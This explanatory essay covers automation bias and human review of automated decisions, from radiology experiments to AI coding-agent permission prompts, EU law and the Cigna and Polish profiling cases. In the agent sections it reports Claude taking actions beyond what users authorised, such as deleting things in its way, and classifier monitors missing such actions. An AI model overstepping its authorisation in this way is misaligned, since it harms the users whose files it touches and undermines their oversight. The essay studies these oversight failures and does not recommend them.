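Reviewers of AI decisions usually see a proposed answer before they form their own. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues gave 27 radiologists 50 mammograms to place in standard categories of suspicion. Each image came with a category supposedly suggested by an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

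| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The rarity of errors can't explain these results, since almost a third of the later suggestions were wrong. Fatigue is also an unlikely cause, because it would affect the results in both columns. The radiologists may have learned to trust the system from its ten good answers. Or they may have anchored on the suggestion, starting from it and adjusting too little, as people do even with numbers they have no reason to trust. The experiment can't distinguish between these two explanations.

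The radiologists also never read the images without the AI, so the experiment can't show how many of the 12 they would have got right by themselves. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, cautions against applying the percentages to clinical practice because the AI was simulated.

*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* reports an experiment in which nine readers assessed 20 brain scans both with and without AI. On scans where the AI wrongly marked an aneurysm, inexperienced readers gave a rating of "unremarkable" 63% of the time without the AI and 23% of the time with it. The rate fell from 60% to 47% for moderately experienced readers and stayed at 63% for very experienced ones. Experience helped in both this experiment and Dratsch's, but with only 30 ratings per group in each condition, this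 is weak evidence that experts are immune to automation bias, especially as Dratsch's experts were not.

A reviewer may also see the right answer and still defer to the AI. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* tested trainee doctors in breast imaging. When the AI's estimate was wrong, the trainees' classification of the images did not get significantly worse, but their decisions about treatment and follow-up did. In 19.4% of the cases they had classified correctly, they changed the patient's management to follow the AI. Testing only whether reviewers could spot the error would not have revealed this.

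### What training and accountability can change

Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed this research in 2010 in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*. They concluded that simple practice does not overcome complacency, that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias, and that both problems affect experts as well as novices.

Training can reduce some errors even if it cannot prevent them all. In a second experiment, with 144 students, Skitka explained to one group how people over-rely on automated aids and how to avoid it. These students followed an average of 2.59 of the six wrong instructions, compared with 3.84 after ordinary training, but they did not miss significantly fewer of the events that the aid failed to report. Adding the word "Verify" to every message had no significant effect on either kind of error, and neither did adding a second crew member.

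Training would plausibly help more with wrong instructions than with missed alarms, because an instruction gives a person something to check at a particular moment. When a machine fails to raise an alarm, the person has to look at the right instrument without a prompt.

The evidence on accountability is mixed. Mosier, Skitka and Heers tested professional pilots on airline-style cockpit automation and told some that they would have to answer for their performance, which made no significant difference. Pilots who said they felt accountable did check the automation more often and make fewer errors, but this may be because careful pilots are more likely to feel accountable. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found in 2000 that making students answerable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions reduced automation bias.

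The pilots also tended to "remember" cues that they expected but that were not there. Reviewers who are asked to explain their approvals afterwards may therefore sincerely report evidence they never saw.

Rewards can also direct attention. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* found that people detected rare targets faster and more accurately when the rewards for different targets were unequal, although rarity had a stronger effect than reward. An employer might conclude that paying people can make them more vigilant, but would then have to consider the cost.

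### The contracting paradox

The Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative summarises a model by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon in which an employer has to pay more to keep people checking an AI system as it becomes more reliable. Bastani and Cachon call this the human-AI contracting paradox. It arises because the employer can't see effort, and as the AI improves, it becomes harder to tell a reviewer who checks everything from one who approves everything.

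Suppose checking one output takes effort that a reviewer values at $1, and a check catches any error. The firm pays a bonus for each final output that turns out to be correct. If the AI errs 10% of the time, checking raises the chance of earning the bonus by ten percentage points, so the bonus must be at least $10 to make checking worthwhile. If the AI errs 1% of the time, the bonus must be at least $100. In general, the bonus must be at least the dollar value the reviewer places on the effort, divided by the AI's error rate.

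| AI error rate | Bonus per correct output | Bonuses for 1,000 outputs | Errors caught | Cost per error caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $10 | $10,000 | 100 | $100 |
| 1% | $100 | $100,000 | 10 | $10,000 |
| 0.1% | $1,000 | $1,000,000 | 1 | $1,000,000 |

Each tenfold improvement in the AI makes a caught error a hundred times as expensive, because errors become ten times as rare and the bonus ten times as large. The effort is worth only $1,000 in every row. At a 1% error rate, a reviewer who checked nothing would still collect $99,000 of the $100,000. The firm would do better to skip the review unless an error costs it more than $10,000. Bastani and Cachon add that a firm might rationally choose a less reliable AI system because it keeps people engaged.

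Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, prove a more general version. As long as pay depends only on whether final outputs are correct, the pay needed to sustain effort grows without limit as the AI's error rate approaches zero. This remains true with random spot checks and with bonuses for overall accuracy or for agreement with other reviewers. The simple bonus must grow in proportion to one over the error rate, as in the table. For more sophisticated schemes, with a reviewer who is indifferent to risk, the proven minimum grows only with the logarithm of one over the error rate. When the error rate falls from 10% to 1%, that minimum doubles, while the simple bonus grows tenfold.

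The result also depends on what the firm may pay for. In the model, pay can't fall below zero, so the firm can't fine a reviewer who lets an error through. Pay also can't depend on who got the answer right. A firm that kept the AI's original outputs could pay $100 for each confirmed correction. At a 1% error rate, this would make checking just as worthwhile, and reviewing 1,000 outputs would cost about $1,000 in bonuses, plus the cost of confirming the corrections. Many reviewers also care about their work or fear losing their jobs, so a firm may get some vigilance without paying extra for it.

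Yin and colleagues propose planting errors and paying reviewers to catch them. If 5% of outputs contain a planted error and each catch earns $20, checking is worth an average of $1 per output however good the AI is, and the bonuses for 1,000 outputs stay at $1,000. Each real error still costs more to catch as errors get rarer, about $105 when the AI errs 1% of the time and $1,050 at 0.1%, but this is a tiny fraction of the cost in the table. They suggest planting the AI's own past mistakes, which a reviewer can't recognise as planted without checking the answer. They tested the scheme only with simulated reviewers, who respond to money exactly as they do in the model, so it still needs a trial with people.

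### Whether people and AI do better together

An experiment by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua fits the paradox's prediction that better AI can make people less careful. *Human-AI collaboration* (Collins, 2024) quotes Ethan Mollick's account of the experiment, in which Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to judge the mathematical ability of 44 job applicants. Recruiters with high-quality AI became careless and made worse decisions than those with low-quality AI or none.

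*Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, however, cites reader studies in which radiologists performed better with AI support. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled the results of 106 experiments. On average, people with AI did better than people alone, but worse than either people or AI alone, whichever was better.

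Combining people with AI tended to beat either one alone when the people were better than the AI, but tended to produce worse results than the AI alone when the AI was better. Combinations also did worse on decision-making tasks than on content creation. Most review of automated decisions therefore happens under the conditions where combinations did worse, and more of it will as AI improves. However, the experiments date from 2020 to 2023 and mostly measured average performance. A reviewer who slightly lowers average accuracy could still be worth having if they stop an error that would ruin the firm.

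*When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) tried to improve the joint performance of people and AI by paying people more for decisions where human judgement was likely to add the most. The bonuses worked, but they also made the task more mentally demanding, so fewer people completed it, and some participants relied less on the AI even where it was demonstrably better than they were.

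## Approval prompts in AI coding agents

AI coding agents have made monitoring a mostly reliable machine part of everyday office work. A coding agent is a language model that writes software and also acts on the developer's computer, where it can edit files, install programs and run shell commands. Shell commands are typed instructions that can do anything from listing a folder to erasing a disk. Some of the harm an agent can do never appears in the finished code, so a developer who reviews only the code may miss it.

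### How an agent asks permission

*Permission modes*, from the AI company Anthropic, describes several settings that control when its coding agent, Claude Code, needs approval to act. In Manual mode, the agent waits for the developer to approve or reject most actions that edit files, run shell commands or reach the network, which puts a human in the loop. In plan mode, the agent studies the code and writes a proposal, and it normally can't edit the source until the developer approves the plan. In auto mode, a second AI model, the classifier, reviews actions in the developer's place, which puts the developer on the loop. A bypass mode skips nearly all checks.

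Prompts come often in Manual mode. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) mentions "dozens or hundreds" of security decisions a day. At 30 seconds each, 200 prompts would take 100 minutes. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 18 software practitioners. One complained that prompts defeat the point of working faster, "because every 10 seconds I have to click something".

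The agent waits for an answer, so developers could read every command carefully, but they would get less done. Many prefer to remove the prompts. Anthropic found that by June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that let some shell commands run without asking, and many of these rules were broad enough to allow almost any command. About 62% of users had tried bypass mode or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions began in bypass mode.

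### Why a 97% approval rate proves little

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. Anthropic acknowledges that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands, but takes the figure as a sign that many users approve them by reflex, a pattern it elsewhere calls approval fatigue.

The approval rate can't show whether users have stopped reading the prompts. Suppose one prompt in 1,000 is dangerous. A perfect reviewer rejects only that one and approves 99.9% of prompts, while someone who never reads them approves 100% and misses the dangerous one. A user who approves 97% rejects 30 prompts in 1,000, but the dangerous one may not be among them.

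Changes in the approval rate are just as hard to interpret. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, from earlier in 2026, reported a rate of 93%. Since then, users may have become less careful, or the agent may have proposed fewer commands that deserved rejection.

The same users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code proposes, which suggests that people engage more with a few large decisions than with many small ones. A plan arrives before the work starts, in ordinary language, and the developer can compare it with what they wanted. But the 39% doesn't measure the share of flawed plans that users catch either. Users reject a plan by choosing "No, keep planning" and asking for changes, so many rejections may reflect a change of mind or personal taste.

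Salerno and colleagues followed the interviews with a survey of 107 practitioners, in which 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skimmed them and 20.6% said they approved them by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. Most (76.6%) said they looked harder at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges. If this selective attention worked, developers could skim nearly all requests and still stop most of the dangerous ones.

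Developers who carefully review an agent's code don't seem to be much more careful when approving its actions. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use agents. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the others. Developers who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents were more likely to do this than those who hadn't (70% compared with 43%), even after the researchers accounted for how often and how long they had used agents.

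### Planting a dangerous command

Measuring whether people notice dangerous prompts requires knowing which prompts are dangerous, so Anthropic ran a study that included a known one. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to work on a coding task in an environment set up for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text changed, so approving it did no damage.

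The testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. The classifier stopped 937, or 89%, when Anthropic gave it the same commands. The published figures are enough to calculate how many commands both stopped.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester rejected | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Together, the classifier and the testers would have stopped 943 commands (89.6%), only six more than the classifier alone. A second reviewer is most useful when they catch what the first one misses, but the testers rejected only 5% of the commands the classifier allowed, compared with 15% of those it blocked. The 5% figure is rough because it rests on six rejections.

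Detection also fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Fatigue or habit could explain the decline, but so could differences between users, if those who click fastest are the ones who reach the fiftieth prompt. Anthropic does not report whether it randomized when the dangerous command appeared.

The initial detection rate matters more than its decline. Turan's simulated reviewer begins by catching everything, while the testers missed about five in six dangerous commands when they were fresh. By the end of a session, they may barely have distinguished dangerous commands from harmless ones. Claude Code users reject 3% of ordinary prompts, and if the testers rejected harmless commands at the same rate, they were only slightly more likely to reject a dangerous command late in a session. Anthropic doesn't report the testers' rejection rate for harmless commands,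 which is needed to check this.

Saving attention for risky commands should have worked well in this test, because the planted commands were clearly dangerous and most of Salerno's respondents said they checked such commands more closely.

### How far to trust the comparison

The testers had nothing to lose, since the code wasn't theirs and they could reasonably assume that a vendor's test environment held nothing of value. Salerno and colleagues found that 82.2% of developers were more willing to grant permission in a controlled or isolated environment, and 30.8% were more careful at work than on personal projects. On the other hand, people who know that someone is evaluating them tend to take more care. The detection rate for developers on their own projects is probably above 13.6%, but it would have to be more than six times that figure to match the classifier.

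Anthropic designed the study and also sells the product, so it has a commercial interest in agents that run without stopping. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), a set of customer stories on Anthropic's site, reports that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions than under the old default. No independent group appears to have repeated the planted-command experiment.

Clearly dangerous commands are also the easiest for a classifier to recognise. In an earlier test, Anthropic ran the classifier on 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what an employee wanted, for example by deleting things in its way. The classifier missed 17% of them, about nine. Some of the 52 were collected because an employee had refused the action, so a person had already caught the danger in those cases.

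In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but misjudged whether the user had consented to the action. A request to "clean up the PR" (a pull request, or proposed change to the code), for example, doesn't authorise the agent to overwrite the project's history. Anthropic concludes that auto mode is "arguably a regression" for someone who approves every action carefully.

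A stricter classifier would miss fewer real cases but wrongly block more ordinary actions. The classifier runs a quick filter, then applies slower reasoning to whatever the filter flags. The filter alone missed 6.6% of the 52 real cases and wrongly blocked 8.5% of 10,000 ordinary actions. Adding the second stage cut wrongful blocks to 0.4% but raised misses to 17%.

Independent researchers have focused on unclear permission. For example, a user might ask an agent to delete old experiment files without saying to delete only their own. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) stress-tested auto mode in April on tasks that deliberately left the limits of permission vague. *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) later ran the same 128 tasks on three products.

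| Product | Out-of-scope actions approved | Authorised actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 13 of 24 (54%) | 19 of 52 (37%) |
| Codex (OpenAI) | 78 of 84 (93%) | 12 of 116 (10%) |
| Qwen Code (Alibaba) | 28 of 35 (80%) | 15 of 49 (31%) |

Yang and colleagues found no significant evidence that any of the checkers could tell the two kinds of action apart. This is far from 89%, but the task was nearly impossible because 132 of the 143 out-of-scope actions broke rules that appeared neither in the request nor in anything the agent had read. A person with only that information would also have to guess. The user knows whose files they meant, so asking them has an advantage, provided they read the prompt.

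### Harm in real sessions

Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, using only accounts that had opted in to this use of their data. An AI model graded how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. A severity of 7 out of 10 meant damage such as deleting rows from a live service's database. At that level or above, 6.3% of flagged manual sessions contained harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of flagged auto mode sessions. The rate was higher in manual sessions at every severity level.

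This comparison was not randomized, and it covers only sessions that the safety systems flagged. Suppose six of every 10,000 sessions did serious harm in either mode. If the safety systems flagged 95 of every 10,000 manual sessions and 250 of every 10,000 auto mode sessions, including all the harmful ones, the harmful share of flagged sessions would be 6.3% in manual mode and 2.4% in auto mode, even though the two modes were equally safe.

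People may also choose Manual mode for their riskiest work. One engineer in Vorwerck's customer stories uses auto mode for most things but turns it off when a session touches production infrastructure and verifies each action by hand. If many users do this, manual sessions will include more of the work that could cause serious harm, and manual review will look worse than it is.

Anthropic recommends that users do as this engineer does and review Claude's actions themselves when making high-stakes changes to production infrastructure. An experiment in which people stopped only 13.6% of dangerous commands casts some doubt on this advice. The advice could still be sound if a developer who has chosen to check a few risky actions, and expects trouble, does much better than a tester on the fortieth routine prompt. That is plausible, but the experiment didn't test it.

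Auto mode became the default for new Claude Code sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans on 14 August, Hall (2026) reported in *PSA*. By 12 November, it was the default for interactive sessions on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). In October, Anthropic announced that most of its other Claude apps would also use auto mode by default on the Pro, Max and Team plans.

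The switch could be better evidence than the flagged sessions, because it moved many people who had never chosen a mode. Anthropic could compare harm across all sessions, flagged or not, in the weeks before and after the switch. No such comparison seems to have been published yet.

In auto mode, Claude Code goes back to manual approvals if the classifier blocks three actions in a row or twenty in one session. The developer may have been away for hours by then. One engineer told Vorwerck about an agent that ran from 10 p.m. to 5 a.m. Someone who returns to a session like that has to take over a process without knowing its current state, a problem Bainbridge described in control rooms.

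### Whether better prompts would help

In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) draw a different lesson from approval fatigue. They accept that people oversee agents badly, but they blame the way companies build and deploy the agents. Developers have to do their own work while checking the agent's. The paper also warns that "oversight degrades the overseer", since its authors expect, as Bainbridge did, that people's skills will fade as the machine takes over the work.

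Mitchell and colleagues also warn of a possible feedback loop, though they don't claim to have observed it. Companies may use approvals as a sign of success when they train or evaluate agents. Tired people approve whatever is fluent and easy to skim, so training could favour agents that produce confident summaries and discourage questions, which would make the next reviewer's job harder.

Companies that build agents could have them finish a logical unit of work and show all the changes together, or ask the user to record a view before seeing the agent's recommendation. Employers could rotate reviewers, enforce breaks and give the review to someone who doesn't gain from an approval. They could also plant known errors and treat a miss as a sign that the reviewer needs a rest. Anthropic's experiment ran a similar check once on each tester, so a company could run one routinely.

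Mitchell and colleagues argue that a search engine returns something to evaluate, while an agent asks for authority to act, so they are not persuaded by the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They agree that better explanations would help but doubt they would be enough, since users seldom study explanations and a wrong one can mislead.

This argument is compatible with Anthropic's numbers because the experiment compared the classifier with people answering today's prompts, which are poor. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) points out that these prompts show a command but not its effect on the user's files. A request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it lets the agent run whatever the script contains. Developers seem to do better with something concrete to look at. Wu and colleagues found that those who inspected diffs,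 which show what has changed line by line, were less likely to approve destructive commands or requests to read secret files. However, this may be because careful developers are more likely to inspect diffs in the first place.

Breaks and rotation can at best keep reviewers fresh, and the fresh testers in the same data caught only about 17%. Any large improvement would have to come from changing what people see, how often they see it, or how much they care.

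An independent experiment tested the first two. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and shopping. Seven of its 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for, and each prompt described the action in plain words. People who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of the overreaching ones. Another group saw only the ten actions that an AI model had escalated, including all seven overreaching ones, and blocked 53.9% of the overreach. Cutting prompts by almost half brought no visible gain, though 18 prompts may be too few to tire anyone.

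Both groups did far better than Anthropic's testers. Plain language may have helped, but so may the short session and the high share of bad actions (more than one in three). The stakes also differed. Some of the overreach was mild enough that a sensible person might accept it, and 88% of those who approved every action let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight.

People could also oversee an agent by stating its limits before it starts. Yang and colleagues resubmitted the recorded actions with requests that now stated the permitted scope, such as whose files the agent could delete. Claude Code's classifier missed 8% of the out-of-scope actions, compared with 67% in a repeat run with the original requests. It also blocked 2% of authorised actions instead of 42%. When all three agents redid the tasks with the limits stated, none proposed an out-of-scope action in 384 runs.

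Those statements were complete and correct because they came from the benchmark's answer key. Ordinary users may not supply statements as good. Another group in Yan's experiment set rules in advance for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. For each, they could choose "allow", "ask" or "never". They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, so they still had to make most of the decisions through prompts, and they approved two-thirds of the overreach they saw there.

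## Laws that require human review, and reviews done in seconds

Anthropic was free to replace its approval prompts after finding that people missed most dangerous commands. A health insurer or a job centre may not have that option, because the law requires a person to take part in its decisions. It can hire enough people to review everything properly, or it can spend less time on each review.

### What European law requires

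Article 14 of the EU's AI Act covers "high-risk" systems, which include many that employers, schools, lenders and police forces use. Its main duties fall on the provider, the company that puts the system on the market. According to the official text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, the provider must design the system so that people can effectively oversee it while it is in use. "As appropriate and proportionate", the people assigned to oversee it must be able to:

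- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for anomalies;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret its output correctly;
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene or stop it, so that it halts in a safe state.

A separate article requires the organisation that uses the system to give this job to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

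The list does not require a person to approve each decision, so a human on the loop can be enough. Article 14 requires a human in the loop only for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a watch list. Nobody may act on such a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. This rule does not apply to policing, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law treats it as disproportionate.

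Article 14 sets no minimum review time, maximum workload or detection rate. Its only requirement on automation bias is that overseers be able to stay aware of it. This may be weak protection, since Skitka's students who had learned about the bias still followed many wrong instructions. Levitina (2024) argues more broadly in *Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act* that EU law does not adequately address the quality of oversight.

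Article 14 doesn't apply yet. The rules for high-risk systems were due to start on 2 August 2026, as the trade body Leaseurope notes, but the EU has postponed them to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for systems built into products. The amending regulation took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The amendment didn't change the wording of Article 14.

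The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, has applied since 2018. Its Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. There are exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still demand human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

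Article 22 covers only fully automated decisions, so an organisation can avoid it by adding a person. European regulators anticipated this in their guidelines, quoted in *Consultation Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), which require oversight to be more than a "token gesture" and warn organisations not to fabricate it. But the paper acknowledges that nobody has fully defined meaningful human intervention.

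In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice dealt with a related way around the rule. SCHUFA, a German credit bureau, scores people on how likely they are to repay their debts. When a rejected loan applicant asked about the data behind the refusal, SCHUFA argued that it had only supplied a score and that the lender had made the decision. The court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that lenders refused almost everyone whose score was too low.

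The judges looked at how lenders used the score rather than who signed the refusal. Under that test, it may not matter why lenders follow the score. A lender that checks every low score and agrees with it would refuse about as many people as one that checks none. The EDPS similarly recommends that organisations treat a system as if it were operating autonomously when staff rely heavily on its recommendations.

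To judge whether review protects anyone, though, we need to know why reviewers agree. Two well-documented systems, one American and one Polish, show how hard that is to find out. Both used simple rules written by people, so the AI Act would probably not have covered them even if it had applied.

### Cigna's bulk denials

In March 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported on internal records from Cigna, a large American health insurer. In many states, a doctor must review a claim before the insurer rejects it on medical grounds. Cigna's system, PxDx (short for "procedure-to-diagnosis"), checks whether the patient's diagnosis is on a list of conditions for which Cigna considers the test or treatment necessary. If it is, Cigna can pay automatically; otherwise, the claim goes to a medical director, a doctor on Cigna's staff, who signs the denial.

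Over two months in 2022, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims in this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. At two minutes a claim, the same work would have occupied about 31 doctors full-time. One former Cigna doctor said that submitting 50 denials at a time took ten seconds.

Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete" and denied that its doctors could reject claims without examining them. In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), a court filing that gives both sides' positions in a lawsuit over PxDx, the company disputes the 1.2-second figure and says its doctors reviewed the procedure, diagnosis code, coverage policy and other basic information before approving a denial. In a separate filing, Cigna (2025) denies that PxDx is an "algorithm".

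The volume of denials limits how long the reviews can have taken, whatever the true average. According to a Cigna spreadsheet, one medical director denied 121,000 claims in January and February 2022. Even a doctor who did nothing else for 40 eight-hour days would have had less than ten seconds for each. That may be enough time to compare a code with a policy, but not to read a patient's file. The calculation relies on former Cigna doctors' statements that the spreadsheet counted denials; Cigna did not answer detailed questions about the numbers.

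At Cigna, cheap review made a large number of decisions possible, whereas in the argument about reviewer capacity, having too many decisions forces reviewers to hurry. Former executives said that the usual review of a denial, by a nurse and then a doctor, could cost a few hundred dollars, so it was cheaper to pay small claims. In 2014, Cigna considered adding a nerve test to the PxDx list and estimated that it would deny 17,800 more claims a year and save $2.4 million, or about $135 per denial. If each denial had needed a $200 review, the reviews would have cost about $3.6 million, more than the denials saved.

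ProPublica's records don't show how often doctors refused to sign, and a refusal rate near zero would not prove that they were signing without checking. If a doctor sees little more than the codes the software has already compared, the doctor has almost no basis for disagreeing and could honestly agree with every denial without considering the patient's circumstances. More time would not help much unless the doctor also saw more of the patient's record.

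Even that may not be enough. Nick van Terheyden, a physician, had a $350 blood test that confirmed a vitamin D deficiency, and Cigna refused to pay for it. When he appealed, a second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because his records showed no earlier deficiency, though he probably could not have documented one without a test. An independent reviewer then found that the test had been necessary, and Cigna paid. The second doctor's letter referred to van Terheyden's records, so the mistake probably came from Cigna's policy, or from how the doctor applied it, rather than from haste.

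Two checks would help show whether Cigna's doctors agreed with the denials or rubber-stamped them. Independent doctors could review a random sample of denials with the patients' full files, which would show how many were wrong. Cigna could also plant claims that qualify for payment under its own policy, mark them for denial, and count how many its doctors send back. Appeal results are less useful because people with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal.

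Patients sued Cigna in a federal court in California in 2023. In March 2025 the judge dismissed their claim for unpaid benefits because they had not identified terms in their plans that entitled them to the money, but let some of them continue to argue that Cigna had breached its duty to plan members and violated California's unfair competition law. According to Courthouse News, the judge said that letting a denial stand because "a medical director pushes the button" conflicts with the plan's plain language. The judge was deciding only whether the allegations, if true, would support a case.

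No court has yet ruled on whether the patients' allegations are true. By August 2026, Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents, according to the two sides' *Joint Stipulation* (2026). The parties proposed that the patients file their request to represent everyone affected by 29 October 2026, and the court has set the trial for 30 November 2027. A similar lawsuit is under way in Connecticut.

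### What Polish job counsellors changed

Poland's system for sorting job seekers left a clearer record because its software logged every change staff made to a computed category. The system scored 24 items of information about each person, including age, education and interview answers. About a third of people ended up in the lowest of its three categories, which in practice offered most of them no support.

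Counsellors changed only 0.58% of these results, according to Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska's *Changing social citizenship through information technology*. The average counsellor was responsible for 234 people in 2014, so this would amount to one or two changes per caseload. But many counsellors knew how to change a category, since 49.3% had done so at least once.

Counsellors could accept the computer's answer with no extra work, but to change it they had to write a justification, and the software displayed a reminder that it recorded all changes. AlgorithmWatch's *Poland* reports that staff mostly lacked the time to consider the results in detail and feared repercussions from supervisors if someone later questioned a decision. In December 2014 the average interview lasted 5.2 minutes, which left about 20 seconds for each question the counsellor had to ask.

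Deference explains the low override rate better than agreement does, given the burden of overriding and because counsellors don't seem to have thought highly of the system. In a government evaluation that AlgorithmWatch cites, 44% of local job centres called profiling useless in their daily work, and 80% said the system should change. A job centre might object to the whole scheme and still think most people were in the right category, so these figures don't rule out agreement.

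The 0.58% also leaves out a less visible kind of override. Counsellors could influence the score through their choice of which fixed answer best matched what a person had told them. The form had no option for homelessness as an obstacle to work, for example, so one counsellor might tick "too much competition" and another "health restrictions". Some made sure that a homeless person ended up in the lowest category, whatever the automatic scoring would have produced. *Profiling the unemployed* (2018), from the German internet research institute HIIG, describes other counsellors who adjusted the category to what the job seeker wanted. Many counsellors, however, treated the computer's answer as final.

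An audit could measure how much the counsellors missed. Suppose experienced staff re-interviewed 1,000 job seekers without seeing the computed categories. If these auditors chose a different category in only six cases, a 0.58% override rate would be about right. If they did so in 150 cases, the counsellors would have caught at most 4% of the errors. Two auditors would have to assess each person separately, because experienced staff also disagree with each other.

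The auditors would need a standard to judge by, and the formula did not provide one. The law called for help appropriate to each person's needs, but the labour ministry had tuned the formula to put 20% of people in the first category, 60% in the second and 20% in the third. It later changed the targets to 15%, 70% and 15%. A counsellor who accepted a result may have been agreeing with a budget decision rather than an assessment of the person.

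Trials could also test the effect of the rules. If some offices had dropped the written justification and the warning, a sharp rise in overrides there would have shown that effort and fear had been holding overrides down. *How Context Matters*, a later study of the same system, finds that policy, organisation, professional standards and technology all shaped how well staff could oversee it. Hiring more counsellors would therefore have addressed only part of the problem.

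### Green's case against relying on oversight

Ben Green argues in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) that rules requiring human review can do harm. Green examined 41 policies and found that they depend on people to catch an algorithm's errors, although the evidence suggests that people can't do this reliably. The promise of a human check still reassures legislators and the public, so agencies can adopt tools that might otherwise seem too flawed or controversial. If a tool then causes harm, the agency and the vendor can blame the employee who made the final decision.

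Poland fits much of this account. The ministry presented the computed category as advice and left the final decision to counsellors, but it gave them little time and discouraged them from disagreeing. People outside the job centres eventually stopped the system. Panoptykon, a digital rights group, went to court to obtain the scoring rules. The state audit office found profiling ineffective and potentially discriminatory, and the human rights commissioner challenged the system in the Constitutional Court. In 2018 the court ruled that parliament, not the government, should have set out which data the system used. The government then decided to abolish the system by December 2019.

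An experiment by Daniela Sele and Marina Chugunova bears on Green's claim that oversight makes algorithms more acceptable. *Putting a Human in the Loop*, on Oxford Law Blogs, describes how 292 students at ETH Zurich predicted other people's performance in a maths test. They could take advice from a statistical model or from other people, knowing that both were equally accurate on average. They chose the model 66% of the time when they had to accept the advice unchanged. That share was seven percentage points higher when they could adjust the advice, and they were also more confident in their predictions.

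The students' adjustments made the predictions less accurate. They were less likely to correct large errors than small ones, and when they did correct a large error, they tended to change the advice by less. Among students who could make adjustments, those who used the model's advice did slightly worse than those who used people's advice, but the difference was not statistically significant.

This supports Green only indirectly, because the students were choosing a tool for themselves, while Green is concerned with what governments adopt and the public accepts. The students also had only short profiles to work from, so they may have had no useful information that the model lacked. A counsellor who has spoken to a job seeker has a better chance of improving on a score, at least if the interview lasts long enough.

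Green proposes requiring an agency to justify using an algorithm and present evidence that its planned oversight works. The public or its representatives would then review the case before the agency could go ahead. Article 14 requires providers to make effective oversight possible, but it does not require anyone to measure whether overseers catch errors.

The evidence on human review is more mixed than Green implies. Yan's volunteers, for example, stopped a far larger share of bad actions than Anthropic's testers did. This wide range is a good reason to test each review arrangement with known errors and a realistic workload before relying on it.

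Requiring proof could also protect a bad status quo. Polish policymakers had criticised the earlier method of allocating help as arbitrary and uneven between regions, and Green's rule would not have required job centres to prove that staff did well without the algorithm. A fair trial would therefore compare staff using the algorithm with staff working alone and with the algorithm alone.

### Who gets the blame

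Someone may still be blamed for a decision even if, as Romanchuk and Bondar fear, nobody can properly answer for it. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. The person nearest to an automated system takes the blame for its failure, even if they had little control over it.

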